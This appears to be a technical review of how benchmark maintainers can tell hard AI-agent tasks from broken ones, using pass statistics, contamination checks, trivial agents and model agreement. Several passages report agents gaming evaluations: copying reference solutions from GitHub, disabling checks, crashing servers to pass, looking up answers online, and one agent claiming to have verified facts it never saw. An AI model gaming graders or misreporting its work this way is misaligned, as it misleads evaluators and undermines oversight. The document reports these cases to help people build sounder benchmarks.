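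The 10% figure implies about 143 hard tasks (50 invalid tasks divided by 0.35), close to OpenAI's 138. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the share of hard tasks that are faulty, 35% versus 59%. The small sample probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because if the 40 tasks were a random sample, a 95% interval for the 35% figure would run from about 22% to 50%.

Brand and Denain judged the tasks strictly. They aimed for an upper bound on the number of invalid tasks, and counted one as invalid because its description mentions negative hours while the tests also cover negative minutes. The number of reviewers probably explains more of the difference from OpenAI's audit, where a flag from one engineer was enough to trigger a second check. If each engineer independently has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle fault, at least one of six will notice it 88% of the time.

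Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels it "Flawed" but still cites the estimate of 5% to 10%. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), published two weeks after OpenAI's audit, the evaluation organisation METR had software maintainers review agents' patches. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and called this "fairly reasonable" because people had screened the tests. This assumption may be good enough for estimating an average, but the pylint and sympy tasks show why it is a poor one for any single task that agents keep failing.

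### The arithmetic of zero passes

Even a long run of failures doesn't rule out a sound task. If an agent has a 2% chance of passing, the probability that it fails 64 times in a row is 0.98⁶⁴, or 27%. The table gives the chance of no passes at other pass rates:

| True pass rate | 5 runs | 64 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 53% | 37% |
| 2% | 90% | 27% | 13% |
| 5% | 77% | 4% | 0.6% |
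| 20% | 33% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Five runs, a common number in published results, reveal little about a task that agents find hard. More runs of the same agent help only up to a point, because every run shares that agent's weaknesses. A task that one model never solves may be easy for another, so it is better to spread the runs over several strong models.

The number of sound tasks that agents still fail matters even more. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken in a way that no agent can get past. As agents improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, and the broken ones make up more of what is left:

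| Tasks solved | Tasks unsolved | Broken share of unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 14% |
| 50 | 50 | 20% |
| 80 | 20 | 50% |
| 88 | 12 | 83% |

If a share b of a benchmark's tasks is unsolvable and agents solve a share s, then b/(1 − s) of the unsolved tasks are broken. Failure by every agent is therefore weak evidence of a fault on a new, difficult benchmark, but strong evidence on one where agents solve almost every task.

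SWE-bench Pro seems to have followed this pattern. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired the benchmark because a growing share of agents' remaining failures came from faults in the tasks. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks, often with small changes to grading scripts, and dropped 89. The best agent then solved all but four of the remaining 642 tasks (99.4%). Almost none of those tasks were therefore too hard for that agent, although some of the dropped tasks may have been hard as well as faulty.

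The calculation assumes that no agent can pass a broken task, which is often wrong. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the original SWE-bench Pro was broken, yet the best score on it had reached 80.3%, so the top-scoring agent must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some had lenient tests, but an agent can also pass an overly strict test if it already knows what the test requires.

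### How contamination hides faults

A model that saw the original solution in training may reproduce a function name that it couldn't have worked out from the instruction. The task then drops off the list of unsolved tasks even though it is still broken.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's audit had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the instruction doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2" (the correct version is 4.1).

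OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 was given the instruction, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different approaches. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the models revealed. Where contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the information away. Each of the three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the instruction for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

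Scores have since risen much further. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% by September 2026, failing only 15 tasks. It therefore passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers judged faulty. The score alone doesn't show whether the model remembered solutions or guessed names from the style of the surrounding code, or whether the reviewers were too quick to call some tasks nearly impossible.

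In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that scored 93.9%, Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorisation. A model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the agent had memorised the solution. The signs included code identical to the gold patch where other approaches would have worked, and distinctive comments that matched the original. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the tasks whose solutions seemed most likely to be memorised. As it added those tasks back, the pass rates of two older models fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview may therefore have memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models couldn't solve.

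Anthropic nevertheless concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the model's higher scores. At the main threshold, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The conclusion is reasonable for average scores, but triage depends on individual tasks. If a model memorises the solutions to 20 of 500 tasks, its score rises by at most four points, but those 20 passes could remove most of the broken tasks from a short list of unsolved ones.

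Agents can also look up the solution during a run. Before Dan and colleagues disabled network access, one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

Contamination can hide faults. To find them, maintainers could list the tasks that agents fail to solve without network access, and examine passes that closely match the gold patch. If such a patch uses a name that appears in neither the instruction nor the existing code, and the tests require that name, the task is faulty even though an agent passed it.

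### Telling hard tasks from broken ones

When no agent passes a task, the most useful thing for maintainers to check is where the agents fail. A test is made up of assertions, which each check one condition. Suppose ten agents repair the household expenses script in ten different ways. If they all produce the right totals but fail the assertion about month labels, the test is probably checking something the instruction doesn't state. If one agent crashes, another counts a month twice and a third runs out of time, the task is more likely to be hard.

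Dan and colleagues found a real example in vuls, a program that scans for security holes. The instruction is to use an application's folder name if no other name is available. Two of their four agent setups did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test requires "Sample". The reference solution removes the ".app" ending, but the instruction doesn't include that step.

However, a shared failure doesn't prove that the task is broken. If all ten agents wrongly leave out refunds, they will all fail on the same monthly total even though the test is correct. Someone still has to compare the test's assertion with the task's instruction.

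#### How far the agents get

Checking how far agents get before failing helps identify faults in the environment. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* compares two tasks from the development of Terminal-Bench 3, both with a pass rate of zero. On iron-codex, 33 attempts failed with a median output of 275,373 tokens, and the task author's solution passes, so the task may be hard. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before any real work began, so they don't show whether the task is hard.

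Progress is less useful for spotting strict tests. In the pylint and sympy tasks, an agent can do everything the instruction describes and still fail. Finishing the work but failing on a single detail is a typical sign of a false rejection, though it can also mean that the last step is hard.

#### Whether the reference solution passes

The Terminal-Bench study put all 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed through a series of checks, and each task received the first label that fitted:

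| Check, in order | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Infrastructure caused at least half of the failures | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
| Strong evidence that an agent can pass by getting round the grader | Passable only by an exploit | 4 |
| The reference solution has run at least once and always passed | Apparently solvable | 78 |
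| None of the above | Unresolved | 21 |

The first three checks found problems in 26 tasks, or 21%, compared with OpenAI's 59.4%. Part of the difference is that Terminal-Bench 3 aims for tasks that current agents can't solve, so more of its unsolved tasks should be sound. The checks also can't detect tests that are too strict. The original pylint fix passes its own tests, so running it would have made that task look sound. A passing reference solution is evidence that one answer works, but not that an agent could find an acceptable answer from the instruction.

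The researchers therefore claim only that the 78 tasks may be genuinely difficult. For 53 of them, the reference solution had only one recorded run, so a solution that passes only some of the time could have gone unnoticed.

Dan and colleagues used a stronger check on the instructions they repaired. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, tried to solve the task from the new instruction. The team accepted the repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This takes much more work than running the reference solution, but a pass is good evidence that the instruction contains enough information.

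#### Whether newer models do better

If successive models pass a task 0%, 5% and then 30% of the time, the task was probably hard rather than broken. A fault becomes more likely if models keep failing the task while they solve harder ones.

When people first screened SWE-bench Verified, they estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each task. In results from Vals AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solves all 45 tasks estimated to take more than an hour but fails 18 of the 455 estimated to take less. If difficulty were the main cause of its failures, it should fail the longer tasks more often, so those 18 tasks would be good candidates for review.

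The time estimates are rough, though. In a small trial that Brand and Denain mention, engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes. Contamination also complicates comparisons over time, because a newer model may have been trained on a solution that an older one wasn't. A pass by a newer model is better evidence that a task is sound if the solution has never been public.

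#### Whether more time helps

Some tasks go unsolved only because agents run out of time. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. After Anthropic applied the maintainers' latest fixes and raised the time limits to four hours, about four times the original, the model scored 92.1%. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3% under the same conditions. Because Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limits together, these results don't show how much each change contributed.

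Anthropic also notes that a model on slower servers completes fewer steps within a fixed time limit. Before reviewing a task that no agent passes, maintainers could run it once with a much longer limit. If the agent then passes, they only have to decide whether the task should measure speed.

The failures may come from the computers that run the benchmark. Epoch AI excludes 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that don't run reliably on its systems, for example because some tests need network access. Agents had passed 11 of these tasks at least once in runs by the benchmark's developers.

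### Having a model assign the blame

Checking all this by hand for hundreds of failed runs is slow, so several groups have tried automatic failure attribution, in which a model decides whether the agent or the task caused a failure. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang first had human annotators classify failures on a software engineering benchmark. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.929.

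The researchers then built AutoTriage, a model that investigates each failed run. They tested three models with three levels of access: text only, read access to files, and a full sandbox for running code and tests. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833, about 90% of the human figure. The sandbox didn't help every model equally, so a judge needs to be capable as well as able to run code.

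Weaker models consistently attributed too many failures to the task, and produced plausible arguments that the agent was not at fault instead of identifying the real cause. In triage, this bias mainly lowers precision. It does the most harm when maintainers act on the flags without a human check, because they may then remove hard tasks that work properly.

Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* covers two benchmarks, and agreement among people on 158 cases had a kappa above 0.84. It reports that the share of failures caused by faulty tasks differed considerably between the two benchmarks, so the precision of flagging tasks that every strong agent fails will differ too.

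Automatic attribution can also blame the agent when the task is at fault. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a study of agents working in many languages, automatically attributes failures to the translation, the grader or the agent. Native or fluent speakers then checked a sample, but they saw the automatic verdict before giving their own, which may have raised agreement. They agreed with about 93% of the labels for consistent failures and 88% for intermittent ones. Agreement was only 68% for Japanese, where several failures blamed on the agent came from the translation. Wrongly blaming the agent is worse for triage than wrongly blaming the task, because the faulty task isn't flagged.

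Failure attribution can find faults that an audit of the task files misses. Dan and colleagues ran four agent setups on every SWE-bench Pro task. A model then read the transcripts, patches, grading logs and tests, and flagged a task if the grader had rejected a reasonable solution. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that a separate audit of the task files had not flagged. The file audit flagged more tasks overall, with 161.

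### Pass rates across stronger and weaker models

Repeated runs make it possible to test statistically whether stronger models do better on a task, even with only a few models. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, propose a method called BSDProbe, which works as follows:

1. Rank six models by their overall score on the benchmark.
2. Collect 20 answers from each model to each question and calculate the share that are correct.
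3. Fit the closest curve that never falls as the models get stronger. Where a stronger model does worse than a weaker one, the fit replaces both results with their average.
4. Measure how badly the curve fits with D = 2T Σ KL(cᵢ, fᵢ), where T is the number of answers per model, cᵢ is model i's actual share of correct answers and fᵢ is the fitted share. KL measures how far apart two probabilities are: KL(c, f) = c ln(c/f) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − f)).
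5. Flag the question if a D this large would be unlikely (a probability of 5% or less) when stronger models really are at least as good.

Here is how this would work on four invented agent tasks, with six agents in order of strength and 20 runs each:

| Task | Passes, from weakest to strongest agent | D |
|---|---|---|
| G | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 19 | 0 |
| H | 2, 6, 14, 8, 18, 20 | 3.7 |
| I | 2, 6, 18, 4, 18, 20 | 22.0 |
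| J | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Task G looks hard but sound, because its pass rate rises steadily. On task H, the fit replaces 14 and 8 with 11 and 11. On task I, the fit is also 11 and 11, but the actual results are much further from it, so D is larger. Task J fits perfectly because its pass rate stays at zero and so never falls. BSDProbe therefore can't flag a task that every agent always fails. It becomes useful for such tasks when a new model gets its first few passes and the maintainers want to know whether success is rising with ability.

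So far, the method's results come from question-and-answer benchmarks, not agent tasks. The share of questions it flagged varied widely, both between benchmarks and with the choice of models:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 48% | 58% |

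These flags mark only possible faults, and it is unlikely that half of GPQA is broken. The researchers checked some of the flags and found real problems, including duplicate answer options, wrong answer keys and an error in their own preparation of the MATH data. But an odd order can also occur when one model specialises in a topic, which may explain why GSM8K's rate jumped when the models came from different families.

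A flat curve is also weak evidence of a fault. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the curve fitted to the Qwen3 models was flat for 62% of the questions. The largest of those models has 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a question it can't answer may be easy for a stronger model.

The number of models also matters. Cutting the answers per model from 20 to 15 changed few decisions, with 90% to 98% agreement on average. Cutting the models from six to three lowered agreement to between 66% and 95%, depending on the benchmark and the models kept.

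For agents, the repeated runs would be expensive. Running six agents 20 times each takes 120 runs per task, or 60,000 for a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified. At a dollar per run, that would cost $60,000, while testing only 30 tasks with few or no passes would cost $3,600. The two best-known leaders cost slightly more than a dollar per run in Vals AI's tests.

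## Do passes by weak agents and very short runs expose faulty graders?

A task with a lenient grader doesn't stand out in the results the way a task that every agent fails does, because a false pass looks like any other pass. But if an agent passes without being able to do the work, or without taking the steps the work requires, the grader has probably accepted something it shouldn't have.

### Agents that do no work

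Maintainers can test for this with agents that ought to fail. The simplest one stops as soon as it starts. None of these agents needs a language model, so running them on a whole benchmark costs very little. On the expenses task, they might work like this:

| Agent | What it does | What a pass would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | Stops immediately | The grader accepts an untouched environment |
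| Constant answer | Writes zero for every month | The grader checks only the file's format |
| Random answer | Writes a plausible total for each month | The right answer is easy to guess |
| List everything | Writes thousands of candidate totals | The grader only looks for the right totals somewhere in the file |

The best-known result comes from TAU-bench. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The do-nothing agent also passes 6% of the retail tasks. In a 2025 talk, Kang said that doing nothing also beats o4-mini-high, though the talk's written summary names o3-mini.

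TAU-bench's grader compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces. On some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for specific text. When the right response is to refuse, as with the non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. An agent that puts all the data in its reply scores slightly higher, 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail, because it also passes tasks where the required text is something short like "4".

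*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run passes 5 of 115 retail tasks, or about 4%, slightly below the earlier 6%. These tasks still catch an agent that wrongly grants the refund, but they can't distinguish an agent that checked the rules and refused from one that never read the request. Until the maintainers repair them, readers should compare airline scores with a floor of 38%, not zero.

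The 2025 paper turned these and other findings into a 43-item checklist, which includes reporting the score of a trivial agent. Of the ten popular benchmarks it assessed, only GAIA did this, reporting results for a search engine. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the tasks, partly because the judging model accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A".

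### Steps that no honest run can skip

Trivial agents expose only the most lenient graders. To find other faulty graders, maintainers can compare each successful run with the shortest honest solution. On the expenses task, an agent has to open the script and change it, so a pass without both actions is suspicious.

Counting steps is a rough way to expose faulty graders. One command can open a file, edit it and run it, and a skilful agent may need two steps where the author expected ten. A more reliable method is to list the actions every honest run must include, then search the transcripts of successful runs for them.

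One CORE-Bench task requires the agent to run three scripts from a published paper and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 opened the plotting script, found the labels in the code and answered without running any of them. Mohl and colleagues, whose scanners flagged the run, confirmed that the fault affects who passes. A simple search for the commands that run the scripts would also have flagged it. Other CORE-Bench answers are easy to guess, such as a p-value of "<0.05".

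An unusual run can still deserve to pass. An agent may repair totals.py correctly without testing it, or remember the fix from training. A remembered fix is weak evidence of the agent's skill, but a pass is still the correct grade.

Strange successful runs are also common. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 successful runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks and classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", with blind retries, missing tests or steps in a confused order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. These patches passed the benchmark's tests, and the study did not independently check whether they were correct, so the runs are at most candidates for review.

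Sahoo and colleagues compared each run with a reference built from at least five other successful runs of the same task. This allows for several valid routes to a solution, which comparing against a single shortest solution doesn't. However, a shortcut taken by most of the successful runs would look normal.

A run-length check also needs accurate run records. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, checked 2,334 public records of TAU-bench airline runs and found that 68% included actions by the grader. The grader works out the correct final database by carrying out the reference solution in the agent's environment, and this adds the solution's actions to the agent's list. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the complete reference solution. A run-length check on these records would miss the runs it is meant to find, so maintainers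 should count the agent's own tool calls in the raw logs.

### Weak agents passing where strong ones fail

Maintainers can also look for tasks that weak agents pass and strong ones fail. This pattern produces a negative correlation in run statistics, but checking for it takes only two agents.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found weak models passing faulty tasks when it searched its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman (2025) define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. A language model searched the transcripts, and people confirmed each successful case. The rates are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some:

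| Benchmark | How agents passed | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashing the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |
| Cybench | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in the code | 0.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading a later version of the code | 0.1% |

On CVE-Bench, CAISI found that several models, including GPT-4o, one of the weaker ones, had passed the same few tasks this way. Running GPT-4o alone would have pointed to some of the faulty tasks.

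The checklist's developers had found another CVE-Bench fault from suspiciously easy passes. Agents consistently passed one type of attack, in which they had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The agents could instead contact the server themselves. Closing this shortcut lowered their success rates by 10%.

When a weak agent passes and a strong one fails, the strong agent's fail may be the wrong grade. Suppose a strong agent adds a grand total to totals.csv, and the grader rejects the extra line. A weaker agent that writes only the twelve monthly totals deserves its pass. The fault in the task is that the grader rejects the strong agent's valid work.

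The supposedly stronger agent may also be no better at that task. Kapoor and colleagues compared models at low and high reasoning effort, and in 21 of 36 comparisons accuracy was the same or lower at high effort.

Sometimes many of the strong agent's runs were never graded. Liu found that one general-purpose agent often ended its TAU-bench conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so only 51% of its runs were graded and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Once Liu graded them all, the agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% on the 41 tasks studied, and its 13-point deficit to another agent disappeared. Much of the gain came from tasks that count as passed whenever the database is unchanged. But 23 of the newly graded passes were on tasks that required a database change, and the agent had made the required change in each.

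A surprising pass can also come from the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found leaked test tasks in TAU-bench's example-based scaffold, which could help a weak model pass even with a perfect grader. Running the same model with another scaffold would help show whether the scaffold or the grader caused the pass.

### Separating luck from a fault

A weak agent sometimes solves a hard task by luck, so one pass is poor evidence of a faulty grader. Repeated runs help. Suppose a weak agent has a 3% chance of passing a sound task and a 50% chance of passing a task with a lenient grader, and it tries each task ten times:

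| Flag the task after | Chance of flagging a sound task | False alarms in 200 sound tasks | Chance of flagging a faulty task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 26% | 53 | 99.9% |
| 2 passes | 3.5% | 7 | 99% |
| 3 passes | 0.3% | 0.6 | 95% |

Requiring three passes instead of one removes nearly all the false alarms and misses only about one faulty task in 20. The best threshold depends on how often the agent passes sound tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of passing a sound task will pass at least three of ten runs about a third of the time, which would trigger a false alarm.

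Repeated runs can't separate a lenient grader from a remembered answer, because an agent that remembers the answer may pass every time. They are also a poor test for tasks that are easy to guess. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a program that outputs a single digit, and Mohl and colleagues note that a guess has a 10% chance of being right. An agent that guesses on all ten runs has only a 7% chance of passing three or more times. The task is faulty because a lucky guess can pass, and counting the plausible answers is an easier way to find that fault.

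A do-nothing agent usually needs only one run per task. On TAU-bench, it leaves the database in the same state every time, so repeated runs give the same score.

Failed attempts to cheat are weaker evidence of a faulty grader. All the models that CAISI checked for guessing on Cybench tried to guess the hidden text on at least one task, and none succeeded. The grader was working properly, so a scanner that flags every such attempt would produce many false alarms.

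### False passes that weak agents don't get

Some graders wrongly pass work only when it is nearly right. A weak agent never gets that close, so its failures make the grader look sound.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty graders in SWE-bench by adding tests in *UTBoost*. In one task, a curve-fitting function must handle missing values. The original test covers only data points with both coordinates missing. One agent's patch passes that test but raises an error when only one coordinate is missing.

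UTBoost finds gaps like this in four steps:

1. Give GPT-4o the problem description, the original tests and an outline of the code. It finds the file, function and lines where new tests belong, then writes them.
2. Run the new tests on the gold patch and on every agent's patch that passed the original tests.
3. Flag the task if the gold patch and an agent's patch get different results.
4. Have two people decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

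Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set that overlaps with it. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests in Verified (16%) and 170 of 599 in Lite (28%). The new tests cost an average of $1.60 per task to write.

They also repaired the program that reads test results from the logs, which had misread some test names. Together the two changes overturned 169 passes in Verified and 176 in Lite. This changed the rank of 11 of 45 agents on Verified and 18 of 44 on Lite. Most of the rank changes on Lite were swaps between agents with similar scores. The leader on Verified lost seven passes and the runner-up lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

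The method works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed, which was 81.6% of Verified at the time. It also finds only differences from the gold patch, so it misses any error that the gold patch and the agents share.

Other false passes depend on shortcuts that weak agents don't find. On Cybench, CAISI saw only o3 and GPT-5, two of the strongest models it tested, pass by finding answers online. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Language models reviewed 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks and counted deliberate shortcuts. The most common was looking up the reference solution in a project's history.

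On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.1 took such a shortcut on 2% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 68%. Among the tasks both models passed, GPT-5.6 Sol alone took a shortcut on 70, and GPT-5.1 alone on one. Testing with only GPT-5.1 would therefore have missed almost all of these shortcuts.

The trend then reversed. GPT-6 Astra took no shortcuts on the compared tasks, and the rate for Claude models fell from 73% with Fable 5 to 11% with Fable 5.1. The runs had different settings for access to the internet and project histories, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the models. Either way, a task may still have a shortcut even if the newest model doesn't take it, so it makes sense to test with a range of old and new models.

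Luo and colleagues separate deliberate shortcuts from cases where the grader accepted poor work. In one MCP-Atlas run, the agent passed despite claiming to have confirmed facts that weren't in the page it had fetched. The distinction matters for judging the agent, but the task needs attention in both cases. CAISI's *Background* similarly judges validity by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule.

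### Why false passes get less attention

An agent's developer has a reason to read the transcript and complain when a grader rejects correct work, but less reason when it accepts incorrect work, because that raises the agent's score. This hurts other developers because, as CAISI points out, loopholes put models that follow the intended rules at a disadvantage.

Reviews of benchmarks have often had the same bias. When 93 software developers screened SWE-bench to create the Verified set, the main concerns were overly specific tests and vague descriptions, both of which lead to false rejections. The 26 tasks with inadequate tests remained in the set. OpenAI's later audit of Verified started from tasks that a model often failed, so it was also less likely to find lenient graders.

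Reading a few random passes is unlikely to correct this. If 0.3% of runs contain a false pass, as on Cybench, a random sample of 75 transcripts has a 20% chance of including one. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends giving a model the intended solution and having it flag every pass that used a different one. Many of the flagged solutions will be valid, so people have to check them. CAISI preferred to start with too many flags and then refine the instructions, because reviewers can dismiss false alarms but won't see the cases the model missed.

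## Can agreement among models overrule the answer key?

Agreement among models can also reveal a wrong answer key. If five models give the same answer and the key has a different one, either the models share a mistake or the key is wrong. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that make unrelated mistakes should give different wrong answers, and an answer they all give is probably right. But language models often make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence against the key.

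### The calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions, and five models agree on one other answer. Each model would give that answer with a probability of 0.8 if the key is wrong and 0.05 if it is right. If the models are independent, all five give it with a probability of 0.8⁵ = 0.33 when the key is wrong and 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003 when it is right. The probability that the key is wrong is then

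(0.05 × 0.33) / (0.05 × 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.0000003) = 99.998%

Now suppose that 2% of the sound questions contain a trap that leads all five models to the same wrong answer. In 10,000 questions, this gives:

| | Questions | All five models agree on another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 500 | 164 |
| Right key, trap | 190 | 190 |
| Right key, no trap | 9,310 | Almost none |

The key is wrong in 164 of the 354 cases, or 46%. Maintainers who replaced the key every time would fix 164 wrong answers but make 190 correct answers wrong. Agreement among the models is still very useful for choosing questions to review, because 46% is about nine times the overall error rate of 5%.

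The probability depends mostly on how common traps are compared with wrong keys. It rises to 90% if traps affect only 0.2% of sound questions, and falls to 14% if traps stay at 2% but only 1% of questions have wrong keys. Adding models doesn't help if they fall for the same traps. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses a similar probability model and calls the chance that all models give the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect these cases.

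### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models make the same mistakes on two leaderboards. On one with 14,042 MMLU questions, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from different developers don't necessarily make independent errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

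These figures probably overstate shared mistakes a little, because they count any answer that differs from the key as a mistake. MMLU-Redux found a wrong key on about 1.4% of MMLU questions, and two good models may agree on those questions because both are right. Accurate models miss few other questions, so wrong keys could explain part of the finding that these models share more errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the benchmark's key is sound, replacing it with the majority answers would make about one answer in six wrong.

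*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. At a correlation of 0.25, for example, five models count as 2.5 independent votes, and adding more models never raises the count above four. The traps in the example above imply a correlation of about 0.28 on sound questions. The formula can still lead to overconfidence. Putting 2.5 independent votes into Bayes' rule gives 98%, far above 46%, because an average correlation doesn't show that the shared errors are concentrated on a few questions.

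Agreement among repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence against the answer key than agreement among different models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, models gave fewer wrong answers, but they more often repeated the same wrong answer across runs.

Another reason not to let models write the key is that it can distort accuracy scores. *Correlated Errors* also scored models against another model's answers instead of the real key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

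### Disagreement as a guide for reviewers

People can avoid these problems by using the models' answers only to choose which questions to inspect. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues did this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) to build "platinum benchmarks", which are cleaned so that a perfect score is possible. They gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They expected models to disagree with the key when the key was wrong, and with one another when the question was unclear. They corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions.

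| Benchmark | Questions | Badly written | Wrong key | Model errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 174 | 3 | 3 | 89% |
| SVAMP (school maths) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| TabFact (facts in tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| MMLU high school maths | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |

Across 14 of the benchmarks, they found 310 badly written questions and only 26 wrong keys. (They relabelled the fifteenth, a set of questions about images, from scratch.) So even when the benchmark was at fault, there was usually no better answer to put in the key. For example, one GSM8K question mentions ten cow stalls and later twenty, so changing the key wouldn't fix it. The key is easy to correct for an SVAMP question that gives the number of bags as 14 and then asks for the number of bags, with 2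 as the expected answer.

The review also found trick questions whose answer keys were correct. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the models had to say what "it" refers to. The correct answer is the coffee, but most of the models chose the pen. With only two options, every model that got it wrong gave the same answer, so a majority vote would have replaced a correct key with a wrong one.

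The search is broad because it requires only one model to disagree with the key, but it misses any faulty question on which all the models match the key. Vendrow and colleagues therefore treat their counts as lower bounds. Their review and MMLU-Redux share 100 questions and differ on one, where the MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Maintainers with less time for review can rank the questions. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level maths questions, flagged questions that many models missed and on which their wrong answers agreed. It also flagged questions with more misses than each model's overall accuracy would predict. Its creators then reviewed all the flagged questions by hand.

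#### Proof is better than a vote

Once a question is under review, whether someone can check the answer matters more than how many models disagree with the key. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems, in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*. A mathematician read all the problem statements twice, edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for automatic grading, for example because a figure was missing or the problem asked for a proof. This review did not cover the reference answers.

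Two judging models later disagreed 338 times about whether GPT-5's answers were correct. Mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and three badly posed problems. The 11% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the mathematicians examined only disputed answers.

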